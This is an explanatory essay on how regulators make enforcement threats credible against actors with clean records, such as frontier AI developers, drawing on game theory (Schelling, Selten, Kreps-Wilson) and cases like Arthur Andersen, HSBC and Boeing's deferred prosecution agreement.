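# Credibility of enforcement threats against actors who have not yet broken a rule

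## What is a threat against an actor who has not broken a rule?

An enforcement threat is a statement by an authority that it will punish an actor for doing a named thing. Legislatures make such threats in criminal codes, regulators in rulebooks, and states to one another. Most of the people and organisations threatened have done nothing wrong, and the authority hopes they never will. It can influence them only through their belief about what would follow a violation. That belief can be weak because the actor expects to escape notice, doubts that the authority would carry out the punishment, or suspects that the authority will punish it whatever it does.

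The theory of such threats comes mainly from Cold War strategy and criminal law. It now applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments would much rather prevent some of the harms they worry about than punish them, so it matters a good deal what a developer with a clean record expects to happen if it breaks a rule.

### Threats, precursor rules and preventive action

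An authority that wants to act before a harm occurs can threaten to punish the harm, forbid some earlier step and punish that, or impose a burden on an actor that has broken no rule. People often confuse these three approaches in public debate, although they leave the actor in very different positions.

When a state announces that it will imprison anyone who kills a pedestrian while driving drunk, it threatens to punish a future violation, and a sober driver loses nothing by it. A regulator would make the same kind of threat if it announced a fine for any developer whose model breaks into other people's computer systems.

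The limit on alcohol in a driver's blood, by contrast, is a precursor rule, meaning a rule against a step that comes before the harm. Police can fine a driver who is over the limit but has hit nobody, and the fine is ordinary punishment because the driver broke a rule. The counterpart in AI development would be fining a developer that skipped a safety test the law requires before release, even if the model harmed no one.

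Suppose a licensing office withdraws a driver's licence after a first epileptic seizure. The driver has broken no rule. The office is acting on what it expects to happen, which makes this preventive action. A government would also be acting preventively if it stopped a developer's lawful training run because officials expected the finished model to be dangerous.

The case for precursor rules is older than AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that a threat must be tied to acts that others can see, and that these acts may be unimportant in themselves. An authority might penalise carrying weapons instead of using them. Someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog might threaten him with a modest punishment for each step he takes toward it. Dividing the conduct into steps also lets the authority punish the first few small transgressions to show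 that it would punish the rest.

A precursor rule still depends on a threat. Until the developer skips the test, the fine for skipping it is only a threat, which the developer can doubt like any other. The rule changes which act the authority has to catch to one that comes earlier and is usually easier to see.

Preventive action is even less like a threat, because the actor cannot avoid it by behaving well. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that pain influences a victim only if it appears to depend on what the victim does. Withdrawing an epileptic driver's licence or stopping a training run can prevent the activity, but only by taking away the means. Such measures give the actor no reason to choose differently, and other actors who see them may conclude that following the rules offers little protection.

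### Schelling's vocabulary

Most of the ideas in *Arms and Influence* are already in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and today's vocabulary largely comes from the earlier book. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), an introduction for military practitioners, however, traces the sustained modern study of coercion to *Arms and Influence*.

Schelling used "threat" narrowly, for a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. He preferred "warning" when the speaker would want to act anyway. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is usually a warning, whereas telling him that one will shoot is a threat. Slantchev (2014), in lecture notes on credible commitments, defines a threat more broadly as a pledge to make an opponent worse off for acting against one's wishes. The broad sense suits regulation better, because outsiders often cannot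 tell whether an agency would want to bring a case. Schelling's sense identifies the harder problem, in which the authority gains by threatening but would lose by punishing.

Credibility is how likely the actor thinks the authority is to carry out the threat. It does not require the punishment to hurt the actor more than the authority. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa had suggested something like this requirement, but Schelling rejected it because a driver can make another driver yield by threatening a collision that would wreck both cars, if the other driver believes the first can no longer stop.

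Deterrence means threatening an actor so that it does not start something, while compellence means threatening it so that it stops or undoes something. Schelling used the adjective "compellent" in his 1960 book and coined the noun in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. The two differ in who has to make the next move. If I park my car across your road, I deter you from driving through and need do nothing more. If you want to make me move by threatening to hit me, you have to drive so fast that only I can prevent the crash. A compellent threat also needs a deadline and a stopping point, because an actor ordered to go back has to know how far. It is therefore simpler to tell a developer not to begin a certain kind of training run than to make it abandon one halfway.

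Compellence often involves a harm that continues until the target complies, so it can be hard to distinguish from preventive action. A government that cuts off a law-abiding developer's supply of chips until the developer installs certain safeguards is using compellence, because the developer can restore the supply by complying. If the government cuts off the supply permanently, the action is preventive, because nothing the developer does will restore it.

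General deterrence is the effect that punishing one actor has on the conduct of others whom the authority has not punished. (Scholars of international relations also use the term for something different, a standing threat that keeps a crisis from arising.) Relying on general deterrence is awkward for an authority facing a handful of large companies, none of which has yet committed the violation it fears most, because the effect cannot begin until someone offends.

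Assurance is the actor's confidence that the authority will not punish it if it complies. Schelling's illustration is the sentence "One more step and I shoot", which deters only if the listener also understands that stopping will save him. He worked the point out in a small game in 1960. Put in terms of enforcement, the target can defy or comply, and the threatener then responds. The target's payoffs are these:

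| | Threatener punishes | Threatener holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Target defies | 1 | 5 |
| Target complies | 0 | 4 |

The threatener earns 5 by punishing a target that has complied and only 4 by sparing it, so the target has good reason to worry that it will be punished even if it complies. If the threatener has bound itself only to punish defiance, the target expects 1 from defying and 0 from complying, so it defies. If the threatener can also bind itself to spare a complier, the target expects 4 from complying and still expects 1 from defying, so it complies even though the threatened punishment is the same.

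### When a threat deters

Schelling found it odd that criminal law had relied on deterrence for so long without a developed theory of it. Such a theory, he thought, would have to cover the profit in the crime, the size of the penalties, the ability of police and courts to catch and convict, society's resolve in applying a penalty that is expensive and disagreeable, the likelihood of mistakes, and how much of all this the criminal knows. He gave no formula, but a simple one follows once the main items have symbols:

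- g is what the actor gains by violating the rule instead of complying.
- F is the size of the penalty, in the same units as g.
- p is the detection probability, the chance that the authority notices a violation and traces it to the actor.
- q is the follow-through probability, the chance that the authority punishes a violation it has detected.
- r is the wrongful-sanction probability, the chance that the authority punishes the actor even though it complied.

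A violator pockets g and pays F with probability p·q. Its expected penalty is p·q·F, and on average it ends up with g − p·q·F. A complier forgoes g and still pays F with probability r, which leaves it with −r·F. The actor does better by complying when

−r·F > g − p·q·F,

which rearranges to

(p·q − r)·F > g.

The bracketed term is how much violating the rule raises the actor's risk of punishment. If it is zero or negative, no penalty, however large, will deter the actor. Complying would not lower its risk of punishment, so the threat gives it no reason to give up the gain from violating.

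A hypothetical developer could earn an extra $100m by skipping a required test and releasing its model months early. The penalty is $1bn. The developer estimates a 0.3 chance of detection, a 0.5 chance that the regulator would then punish it, and a 0.02 chance of wrongful punishment.

| Developer's beliefs | (p·q − r)·F | Choice when g = $100m |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, q = 0.5, r = 0.02 | $130m | complies |
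| q falls to 0.3, the rest unchanged | $70m | violates |
| r rises to 0.06, the rest unchanged | $90m | violates |

Either change alone ends deterrence. The tipping points are a q of 0.4 and an r of 0.05, so a small shift in the developer's opinion of the regulator is enough. The left side is much more sensitive to r than to q. A rise of one percentage point in r lowers it by $10m. A one-point fall in q lowers it by $3m, because follow-through matters only in the 30 per cent of cases that the regulator detects. At these numbers, a slight suspicion of unfair treatment weakens deterrence as much as considerable doubt about whether the regulator will follow through.

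A penalty above about $1.43bn could fix the middle case, but a large penalty creates other problems when violations are hard to detect.

The condition rests on some simplifications. It treats a one per cent chance of losing $1bn as equal to a certain loss of $10m, though a company that $1bn would bankrupt might not. It assumes that a wrongful penalty is as large as a deserved one. It also lets a punished violator keep its gain. Schelling assumed the opposite in a calculation of his own. His target gains 1 if the threatener does not act, but loses both that gain and a further X if it does, so the threat works once the probability that it is carried out exceeds 1/(1 + X). If the regulator in the example could also take away the developer's $100m gain, the left side would rise by p·q·g. When r is 0.06, this adds $15m, just enough to restore deterrence. When q has fallen to 0.3, it adds only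 $9m, and the developer still violates.

The analysis also assumes that the actor calculates at all. Schelling defended this assumption as productive for theory and wanted its results used as a benchmark for real behaviour, which might be quite different. He distinguished burglars who steal for money, whom a high enough risk of conviction will stop, from burglars who steal for fun, whom the same risk will not stop. He also noted that a group's decision can look irrational simply because its members want different things. A company's lawyers may put q at 0.5 while the executive who approves the release puts it at 0.1, and the decision may depend on the executive's figure.

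As that example suggests, the most important feature of the condition is that p, q and r are the actor's beliefs. The true frequencies matter only so far as the actor learns of them. Schelling borrowed an illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks unmolested past London police who know what he does. He carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on the detonator, but by his own account the device protects him only because the police believe he would use it.

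A regulator that would punish nine out of ten detected violations gets little benefit from its resolve if the developer thinks the figure is three out of ten. In the example, the developer breaks the rule and learns the true figure too late to be deterred. Conversely, a regulator that would never punish anyone, perhaps because punishing would harm its own interests too much, can still deter a developer that puts q at 0.5, at least until someone tests the threat. An actor that has never broken a rule has no experience of being punished for it, so it must base its estimates on what the authority says, how the authority has arranged its affairs, and what has happened to others.

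## Why might an authority not carry out its threat?

Suppose a regulator notices every violation and never punishes anyone by mistake, so that p is 1 and r is 0. A developer may still doubt the regulator's threat because of the commitment problem, which is that the regulator may no longer have a reason to punish a violation once it has happened.

### The game solved backwards

Take the developer from the earlier example, which could gain $100m by skipping a required safety test. Assume that skipping it leads to an accident that costs the public $500m. The regulator, which cares about the public's losses, then decides whether to impose the $1bn penalty. Doing so costs the public a further $200m in legal expenses and disruption to the developer's customers, even after counting whatever the public gains from the fine. In millions of dollars, the outcomes are:

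| What happens | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0 | 0 |
| Developer violates, regulator lets it go | +100 | −500 |
| Developer violates, regulator punishes | −900 | −700 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Once the developer has violated the rule, the regulator loses 500 if it does nothing and 700 if it punishes the developer, so it does nothing. The developer foresees this and violates the rule, because it gains 100 by violating and 0 by complying. The regulator ends up 500 worse off than if the developer had believed the threat.

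The regulator's payoff includes the accident's cost whether or not it punishes the developer, so that cost does not affect its decision. A worse accident would make the regulator angrier, but the fine would not undo any more of the damage. Raising the penalty to $10bn does not make the threat more credible either, since it only changes the developer's payoff in an outcome that neither side expects.

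In another pair of plans, the developer complies and the regulator intends to punish any violation. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, since neither could do better by changing its own plan alone. But the regulator loses nothing by planning to punish only because it never has to do so. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be its best choice at every point the game could reach, even points it never does reach. The regulator's plan fails this test because, once the developer has violated the rule, punishing is not the regulator's best choice.

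The result depends on the $200m. If punishing the developer would recover stolen money, stop an ongoing harm, or advance the career of the official in charge, the regulator might want to do it, and the threat would be what Schelling called a warning. The result also requires the developer to be fairly sure of the regulator's payoffs, because in this example it complies as soon as it puts the chance of punishment above one in ten. Backward induction therefore undermines threats most when everyone can see that carrying them out would cost the authority a lot.

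### Time inconsistency

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to follow when the time comes to carry it out. This can be true even when nobody's goals have changed and nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where a government wants no houses. The government announces that it will build no dams or levees there, and if people believed this, nobody would live on the plain. But builders expect the government to protect the houses once they are up, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. It breaks its word because it cares about the people in the houses, and this can happen even if it is neither weak nor corrupt. Builders would find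 the threat easier to believe if the government cared less about those people.

Kydland and Prescott added that people build on the flood plain only if no law forbids it. Such a law is a precursor rule, and the threat to enforce it is more credible because stopping a builder at the foundations does much less harm than leaving an inhabited town to flood. The problem remains if an official finds a finished street, because enforcing the law would then mean demolishing it.

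### Why a series of offenders may not help

A regulator usually deals with more than one company, so it seems to have good reason to punish the first offender, even at a loss to itself, to deter the rest. Selten examined this reasoning in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), using a chain of shops in place of a regulator.

A retail chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. One town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival enters, the chain can either share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. The chain would like to threaten all 20 rivals with a price war.

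In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival enters because it knows this. A price war in the nineteenth town would not keep the twentieth rival out, so the chain would gain nothing by fighting there. The nineteenth rival can work this out and enters as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain earns 40.

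The paradox is that the chain can earn more by ignoring the argument. Suppose it resolves to fight in the first 17 towns. If that keeps all 17 rivals out, it earns 91. Even if 10 of them enter and suffer a price war, it earns 41, still slightly more than under the logical solution. Selten accepted that the induction was correct but admitted that in the chain's place he would fight anyway.

In the chain-store argument, a chain has no reason to fight a competitor in the last town, since no later competitors remain to deter, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier town. This holds only if everyone knows which town is last and is certain of the chain's payoffs. A little doubt about either can make fighting worthwhile, because a reputation for fighting may then deter later competitors. Having many potential offenders to deter is not enough without such doubt. A regulator that supervises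 five large companies also has far fewer potential offenders to deter than one that inspects thousands of restaurants, so it has less to gain from a reputation for enforcement.

### What punishment costs the authority

The $200m in the example stands for several drawbacks of carrying out the threat. The most familiar is harm to people who did nothing wrong, and the standard example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

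In March 2002 US prosecutors revealed that they had charged Andersen with obstructing justice, because its staff had shredded documents about Enron, a client that had collapsed. Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. Clients left before the trial began. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. In October the court sentenced the firm to a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

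The official penalty Arthur Andersen faced was trivial, but prosecution put the firm out of business. Prosecutors could choose whether to inflict that harm but could not reduce it. The firm's collapse also left companies that needed a large auditor with four to choose from instead of five.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen may have made prosecutors too cautious. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff found no publicly traded company convicted in federal court between 2001 and 2010 that had failed because of the conviction. This is good evidence that companies often survive, but weaker evidence about the most fragile ones, since prosecutors had presumably spared some of the companies they thought a conviction would destroy.

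US prosecutors spared HSBC, a British bank, from trial after it admitted in December 2012 that failures in its money-laundering controls had let drug traffickers pass at least $881m through its US business. The bank paid about $1.9bn and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets certain conditions. Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, said that HSBC would almost certainly have lost its US banking licence if prosecuted, and that a prosecution would have destabilised the banking system. Staff of a congressional committee reported in 2016 that the department's leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to prosecute the bank. The department had the charges dismissed after the agreement ended in December 2017.

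While the department was deciding, Britain's finance minister also wrote to the head of the US central bank to warn of the danger to financial stability. Governments can also threaten retaliation. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95bn in September 2025 over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a trade investigation.

A government may not carry out a threat against a supplier it cannot easily replace, because a penalty that crippled the supplier would also hurt the government. In September 2026, for example, the US Defense Department added $13.4bn to Boeing's contract for tanker aircraft, to cover sales to foreign militaries, according to Law360's *DOD Boosts Boeing Aircraft Contract Ceiling By $13.4B*.

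Even when punishment would harm nobody else, a large case occupies lawyers whom a small agency needs for other work. In January 1969 the US government sued IBM for monopolising the computer market, and it dropped the case 13 years later. A company that can afford such a long case makes punishment more expensive by being willing to fight.

Officials may also have interests of their own. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit, which is usually called capture. An official who hopes to work in the industry, or relies on it for technical advice, may have personal reasons not to punish a company even when the public would benefit. This differs from time inconsistency because the authority and the public want different things. It makes little difference to a company estimating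 q which of the two explains the regulator's reluctance.

### Boeing's broken agreement

HSBC kept to its agreement long enough for prosecutors to drop the charges. Boeing did not, so its case is closer to a test of what prosecutors do when a company defies an explicit threat.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. On the same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement in which Boeing admitted responsibility. If Boeing kept its promises for three years, it would avoid prosecution.

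A panel came off a 737 MAX in flight two days before the three-year agreement ran out, the families' lawyer writes in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper anti-fraud programme, according to the timeline in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor.

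After Donald Trump took office, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea, and in May 2025 it signed an agreement not to prosecute Boeing. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) gives the terms as a $243.6m fine, $444.5m for the victims' families and $455m to be spent on compliance, safety and quality. Boeing would choose a consultant in place of an independent monitor.

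Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports. Judge O'Connor called this claim "unserious" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the charge. He also thought that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He still dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, because precedent did not let him refuse merely for disagreeing with the prosecutors about the public interest.

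The families appealed and lost in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It also read the new agreement as allowing prosecutors to bring the charge again if Boeing breaks its terms, so Boeing now faces much the same threat as in 2021. In May, Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* that the court had refused to rehear the case. By September, payments to the families were about to start, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*.

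Boeing avoided the conviction that prosecutors had threatened, but it was still punished, since the second agreement cost it another $1.1bn. It is less clear why prosecutors relented. They told the court that the outcome of a trial was uncertain, that a settlement would bring immediate benefits and that Boeing had made progress on compliance. They did not cite the government's need for aircraft. The officials who settled in 2025 also served a different administration from those who had declared the breach. A company whose project will take several years has to guess what future officials will want, as well as what present ones would do.

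A smaller penalty was easier for the FAA to enforce because it did not risk ruining the company. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1m for a series of safety violations, some of them connected with the panel accident. Boeing paid in 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

The expected penalty for breaking a rule is p × q × F, where p is the probability of detection, q is the probability that the authority imposes the penalty once it detects a violation, and F is the size of the penalty. If the authority is reluctant to impose large penalties, q falls as F rises, and a larger threat can deter less. With a detection probability of 0.3, a $1bn penalty that the authority would impose half the time has an expected value of $150m, while a $4bn penalty that it would impose only one time in ten has an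 expected value of $120m.

### Can an authority simply resolve to punish?

An authority may not be able to solve the problem by sincerely deciding now to punish any violation, whatever the consequences. The philosopher Kavka (1978) argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* that a rational and morally good agent could not make such a decision in some of the cases where it matters most.

Kavka's main example is a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka thought such situations rare, because a bluff is usually enough. But he noted that bluffing may fail for a poor liar, or for a group that decides collectively. A public agency decides collectively, and its meetings, memos and leaks could expose a bluff.

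Kavka first argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. We normally judge an intention by the intended act, because the act is the intention's only important effect. A deterrent intention also affects what the other side does, and if it works, the intended act never happens.

Kavka next claimed that a good and rational agent cannot form the intention to retaliate, however right it would be to form it. Intending something rationally means being disposed to do it because of one's reasons for doing it. This agent has reasons to *have* the intention, but knows that it will have conclusive reasons not to act on it. It can promise itself to retaliate, but that will not make it intend to. Kavka described such an agent as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". He suggested that it might escape by deliberately corrupting itself, so that it became willing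 to retaliate.

David Gauthier, another philosopher, replied in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out. Suppose the regulator in the game could lower the chance of a violation from 100 to 20 per cent by sincerely intending to punish. Its expected loss would fall from 500 to 140 (20 per cent of 700). Gauthier would have the regulator judge the whole policy by that comparison, and then punish the occasional violator because the policy requires it.

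Critics accepted that intending to punish might benefit an agent but denied that this made the punishment itself rational. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, objects that Gauthier never ruled out "rational irrationality", in which an agent has good reason to make itself do something that is still irrational at the time of acting. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, contrasts Gauthier's view with that of Kavka and David Lewis, who were willing to assess making a threat separately from carrying it out.

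Gauthier later gave up much of this argument. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that an agent should go through with a plan only if it can still expect to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. Someone who returns a favour usually passes this test, because without the promise to return it there would have been no favour. A regulator whose threat has failed does not pass, because punishing leaves it at −700, and it would be at −500 if it had never made the threat. According to MacIntosh (2013), Gauthier held in 1984 that it was rational to fulfil both assurances and threats of retaliation, but by 1994 he held this only of assurances.

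If Gauthier was right to revise his view, willpower does not solve the problem of backward induction, and Kavka's suggestion of becoming a different sort of agent looks more useful. An agency can do that without corrupting anyone by giving the decision to a prosecutor who cares little about job losses or unstable banks. This works only if nobody can overrule the prosecutor when a case arrives, as the Justice Department's leaders overruled their prosecutors in the HSBC case.

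## What makes a threat believable before it is tested?

A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance so that punishing a violation later will be automatic, better for the regulator than letting it go, or someone else's decision. One example is a prosecutor who cares little about job losses. In the game between the regulator and the developer, punishing left the regulator $200m worse off than doing nothing, so a device has to make up that difference or take the decision away from the regulator. The developer also has to know about the device, or its estimate of q won't change.

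### Delegation to a tougher enforcer

Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) made the classic case for delegation. A government that promises low inflation is later tempted to break its promise, because unexpected inflation temporarily raises employment. Rogoff showed that the public can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But the banker should not care only about inflation, because such a banker would hold prices steady through an economic shock regardless of the effect on jobs. Similarly, a prosecutor who ignores all side effects makes a very credible threat, but would also prosecute a bank whose collapse would bring down several others.

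Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee (1989) model tax audits in *Delegation as Commitment*. A government wants taxpayers to expect audits, but auditing people who have already filed honest returns wastes money. In their model, the government can solve this problem by handing audits to a manager whose contract makes auditing worthwhile for the manager. The contract has to be public and hard to change secretly once the returns are in.

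The crudest such contract rewards the enforcer for convictions. Dilmé and Garrett (2015) observe in *Residual Deterrence* that explicit rewards of this kind are fairly common, though often controversial or illegal. Their best-known example is the police department in Ferguson, Missouri, which focused on raising revenue from tickets. An enforcer paid for convictions gains nothing by preventing offences and has some reason to pursue people who have done little or nothing wrong. In the first numerical example, where detection had a probability of 0.3 and the penalty was $1bn, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 added $60m to the deterrent. If the enforcer also raised r, the chance of wrongful punishment, by six percentage points, that would cancel the entire gain.

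### Reputation

Selten's retail chain could not deter its rivals because they knew exactly what it would gain and lose by fighting. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson made the rivals slightly unsure of this, which largely resolved the paradox. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts reached a similar result in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, published in the same journal issue.

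Suppose the regulator supervises five developers, which decide one after another whether to skip the safety test. They all think there is a 1-in-500 chance that the regulator is a zealot who would punish every violation at any cost. Otherwise it has the ordinary payoffs given earlier. Each developer complies if it thinks the chance of punishment is above one in ten. Kreps and Wilson's solution gives these results for the first four:

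| Developer | Chance that the regulator would punish a violation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | complies |
| Second | 100% | complies |
| Third | 20% | complies |
| Fourth | 2% | violates |

If five developers could each break a rule in turn, an ordinary regulator would punish the first violation, because leniency would reveal that it was not a zealot, who always punishes, and the other four would then violate. This reasoning weakens near the end. The fifth developer knows that an ordinary regulator will have no later developers to deter, so it complies only if it suspects that the regulator is a zealot. Punishing the fourth developer could create that suspicion only if ordinary regulators seldom punished at that stage.

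The first three developers comply even though the regulator has never punished anyone, because a very slight doubt that it would let a violation go unpunished is enough to deter them. It also helps that the penalty is ten times the gain from violating, so even a regulator that supervises only five companies can have a useful reputation.

A reputation of this kind requires little actual punishment while it works, but one act of leniency destroys it. It also belongs to the officeholder, so a change of administration can erase it. The pattern in the table is only a guide, because real companies can violate more than once and seldom know which of them will be last.

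A reputation may fade even without leniency. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, a regulator gains from convictions but incurs costs both for inspecting and for starting or stopping inspections. Firms can see only the convictions. After a conviction, they offend less for several periods because the switching cost keeps the regulator inspecting for a while. Later they suspect that it has stopped and start offending again. Without the switching cost, a conviction has no effect on later conduct.

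In Dilmé and Garrett's model, a permanent increase in the penalty also raises the average rate of offending in the long run, because the regulator inspects less and convicts fewer firms, so there are fewer of these quiet spells. They warn that this result depends on details of the model. The fading of deterrence after a conviction is the more awkward problem for an authority whose targets have all behaved well so far, since it has no recent convictions to point to.

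### Automatic penalties

A legislature can try to remove the decision to punish. The European Union came close to this in 2011, when it changed its rules on eurozone governments that run excessive deficits. Previously, a majority of finance ministers had to vote for a fine. Under the new rules, a fine recommended by the European Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of them votes against it.

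In July 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits, which exposed each country to a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of its national income. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed. The reform had made the last step nearly automatic, but the step before it still belonged to officials who did not want to fine Spain. (The procedure that restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 went further, since no member of the Security Council could veto it.)

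Officials who dislike a mandatory penalty can also decline to find a violation. American prosecutors, for example, can avoid a mandatory minimum sentence by charging a lesser offence. The rule then raises q on paper but applies to fewer violations.

Automatic penalties, when they work, also fall on offenders whose punishment does far more harm than their offence. They are therefore best suited to modest fines for violations that are hard to dispute, such as filing a report late, which an official can confirm by checking the date.

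### Bonds

A bond is money that a company hands over before it starts an activity and recovers only if it complies. It makes the threat of a penalty more believable because the authority already holds the money. The authority doesn't have to win a long case to collect, and the company has to sue to get the money back. Losing the bond is also less likely to bankrupt the company than a later fine, since the company has already been managing without the cash, so the authority has less reason to be lenient.

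US law requires coal companies to post a bond before they open a surface mine, so that the state can restore the land if the company fails to. Some states let large companies "self-bond", which means promising to pay out of their own funds. When Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in 2015, Wyoming held such a promise for $411m but accepted a priority claim of $61m instead. With a self-bond, as with no bond at all, the regulator has to collect the money from a company that may not survive paying it.

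Real bonds are expensive, even for companies that comply. If a developer could earn 8 per cent a year on its money elsewhere, a $1bn bond would cost it $80m a year, not much less than the $100m it would gain by skipping the test. A small competitor might be unable to raise the money. The authority may also be tempted to keep a compliant company's deposit, so it is safer for a court or a bank to hold it.

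### Enforcement by private parties

An agency's reluctance to sue matters less if other people can bring the case. The US False Claims Act lets private individuals sue companies on the government's behalf for defrauding it. A successful plaintiff usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. An agency may hesitate to sue the navy's only supplier of some component, but a whistleblower who stands to collect $30m has little reason to hold back.

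In 2023, however, the Supreme Court held in *Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* that the Justice Department may step into such a case and seek its dismissal over the whistleblower's objection, and that judges should nearly always grant the request.

Private lawsuits are also a poor way to enforce precursor rules. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people in its files as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not claim damages in federal court because the bureau had not sent their files to anyone. A developer that skips a safety test may also have injured nobody yet, so no one would have the right to sue.

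Once a legislature lets outsiders sue, the regulator cannot promise a company that none of them will sue it. Some plaintiffs will bring weak cases in the hope of a settlement, which raises r. Private enforcement therefore makes punishment more credible but weakens assurance.

### Public pledges

A minister who announces on television that the next violation will bring a $1bn fine would find it embarrassing not to impose one. The political scientist James Fearon developed this idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Leaders who publicly threaten another state and then back down lose support at home, a loss now called an audience cost. Leaders who expect to back down therefore have reason to avoid such threats, which makes the threats that are made more believable. The regulator in the example would punish if breaking its word cost it the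 equivalent of more than $200m.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Michael Tomz, 2007) found support for the first step. In its survey experiments, Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and abandoned it than of one who stayed out of the dispute.

Historical evidence offers less support than surveys do for audience costs, the public penalty leaders face for backing down from a threat. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found that leaders tend to keep their threats vague, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. In *Audience Costs*, Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had mattered in any of them. People may well say in surveys that they dislike empty threats, yet be concerned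 with other things during a crisis.

*When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), reports further survey experiments in which the public was more forgiving of a president who cited new information when backing down. A regulator can usually find new information to cite, such as the progress on compliance that prosecutors cited when they settled with Boeing. Far fewer people follow a regulator's promises than a president's threats of war, so a pledge probably adds little to q unless legislators or journalists have some reason to remember it.

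### Escalating penalties

Authorities are more willing to impose small penalties than large ones, so they can start with a small penalty and raise it for actors that fail to reform. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) studies how the US Environmental Protection Agency does this under the Clean Air Act. If a plant has serious or repeated violations, the agency can label it a "high priority violator". The plant then faces more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines, and it can lose the label only by resolving every outstanding violation.

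A Texas oil refinery got the label in 2011, after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open and benzene leaked out. In 2012 it had another small release, of a type it had had before, and the label doubled the fine. The refinery then invested twice in pollution control and monitoring, and lost the label in 2013.

Much of the deterrence comes from the threat of high fines later, so the agency can keep early fines low. It has good reason to, because bankruptcy law, political pressure and legal caps limit what it can charge, and it would lose political support if it closed plants over small infractions. A low first fine also gives a plant time to fix the problem.

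Blundell and colleagues studied records on 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. Plants invested in pollution control in 4.9 per cent of their quarters as ordinary violators and 17.5 per cent of their quarters as high priority violators. The high priority label may not have caused the extra investment, because plants with the label had worse problems to fix. The researchers therefore estimated what fines, inspections and investment cost each kind of plant, and used the estimates to simulate other policies.

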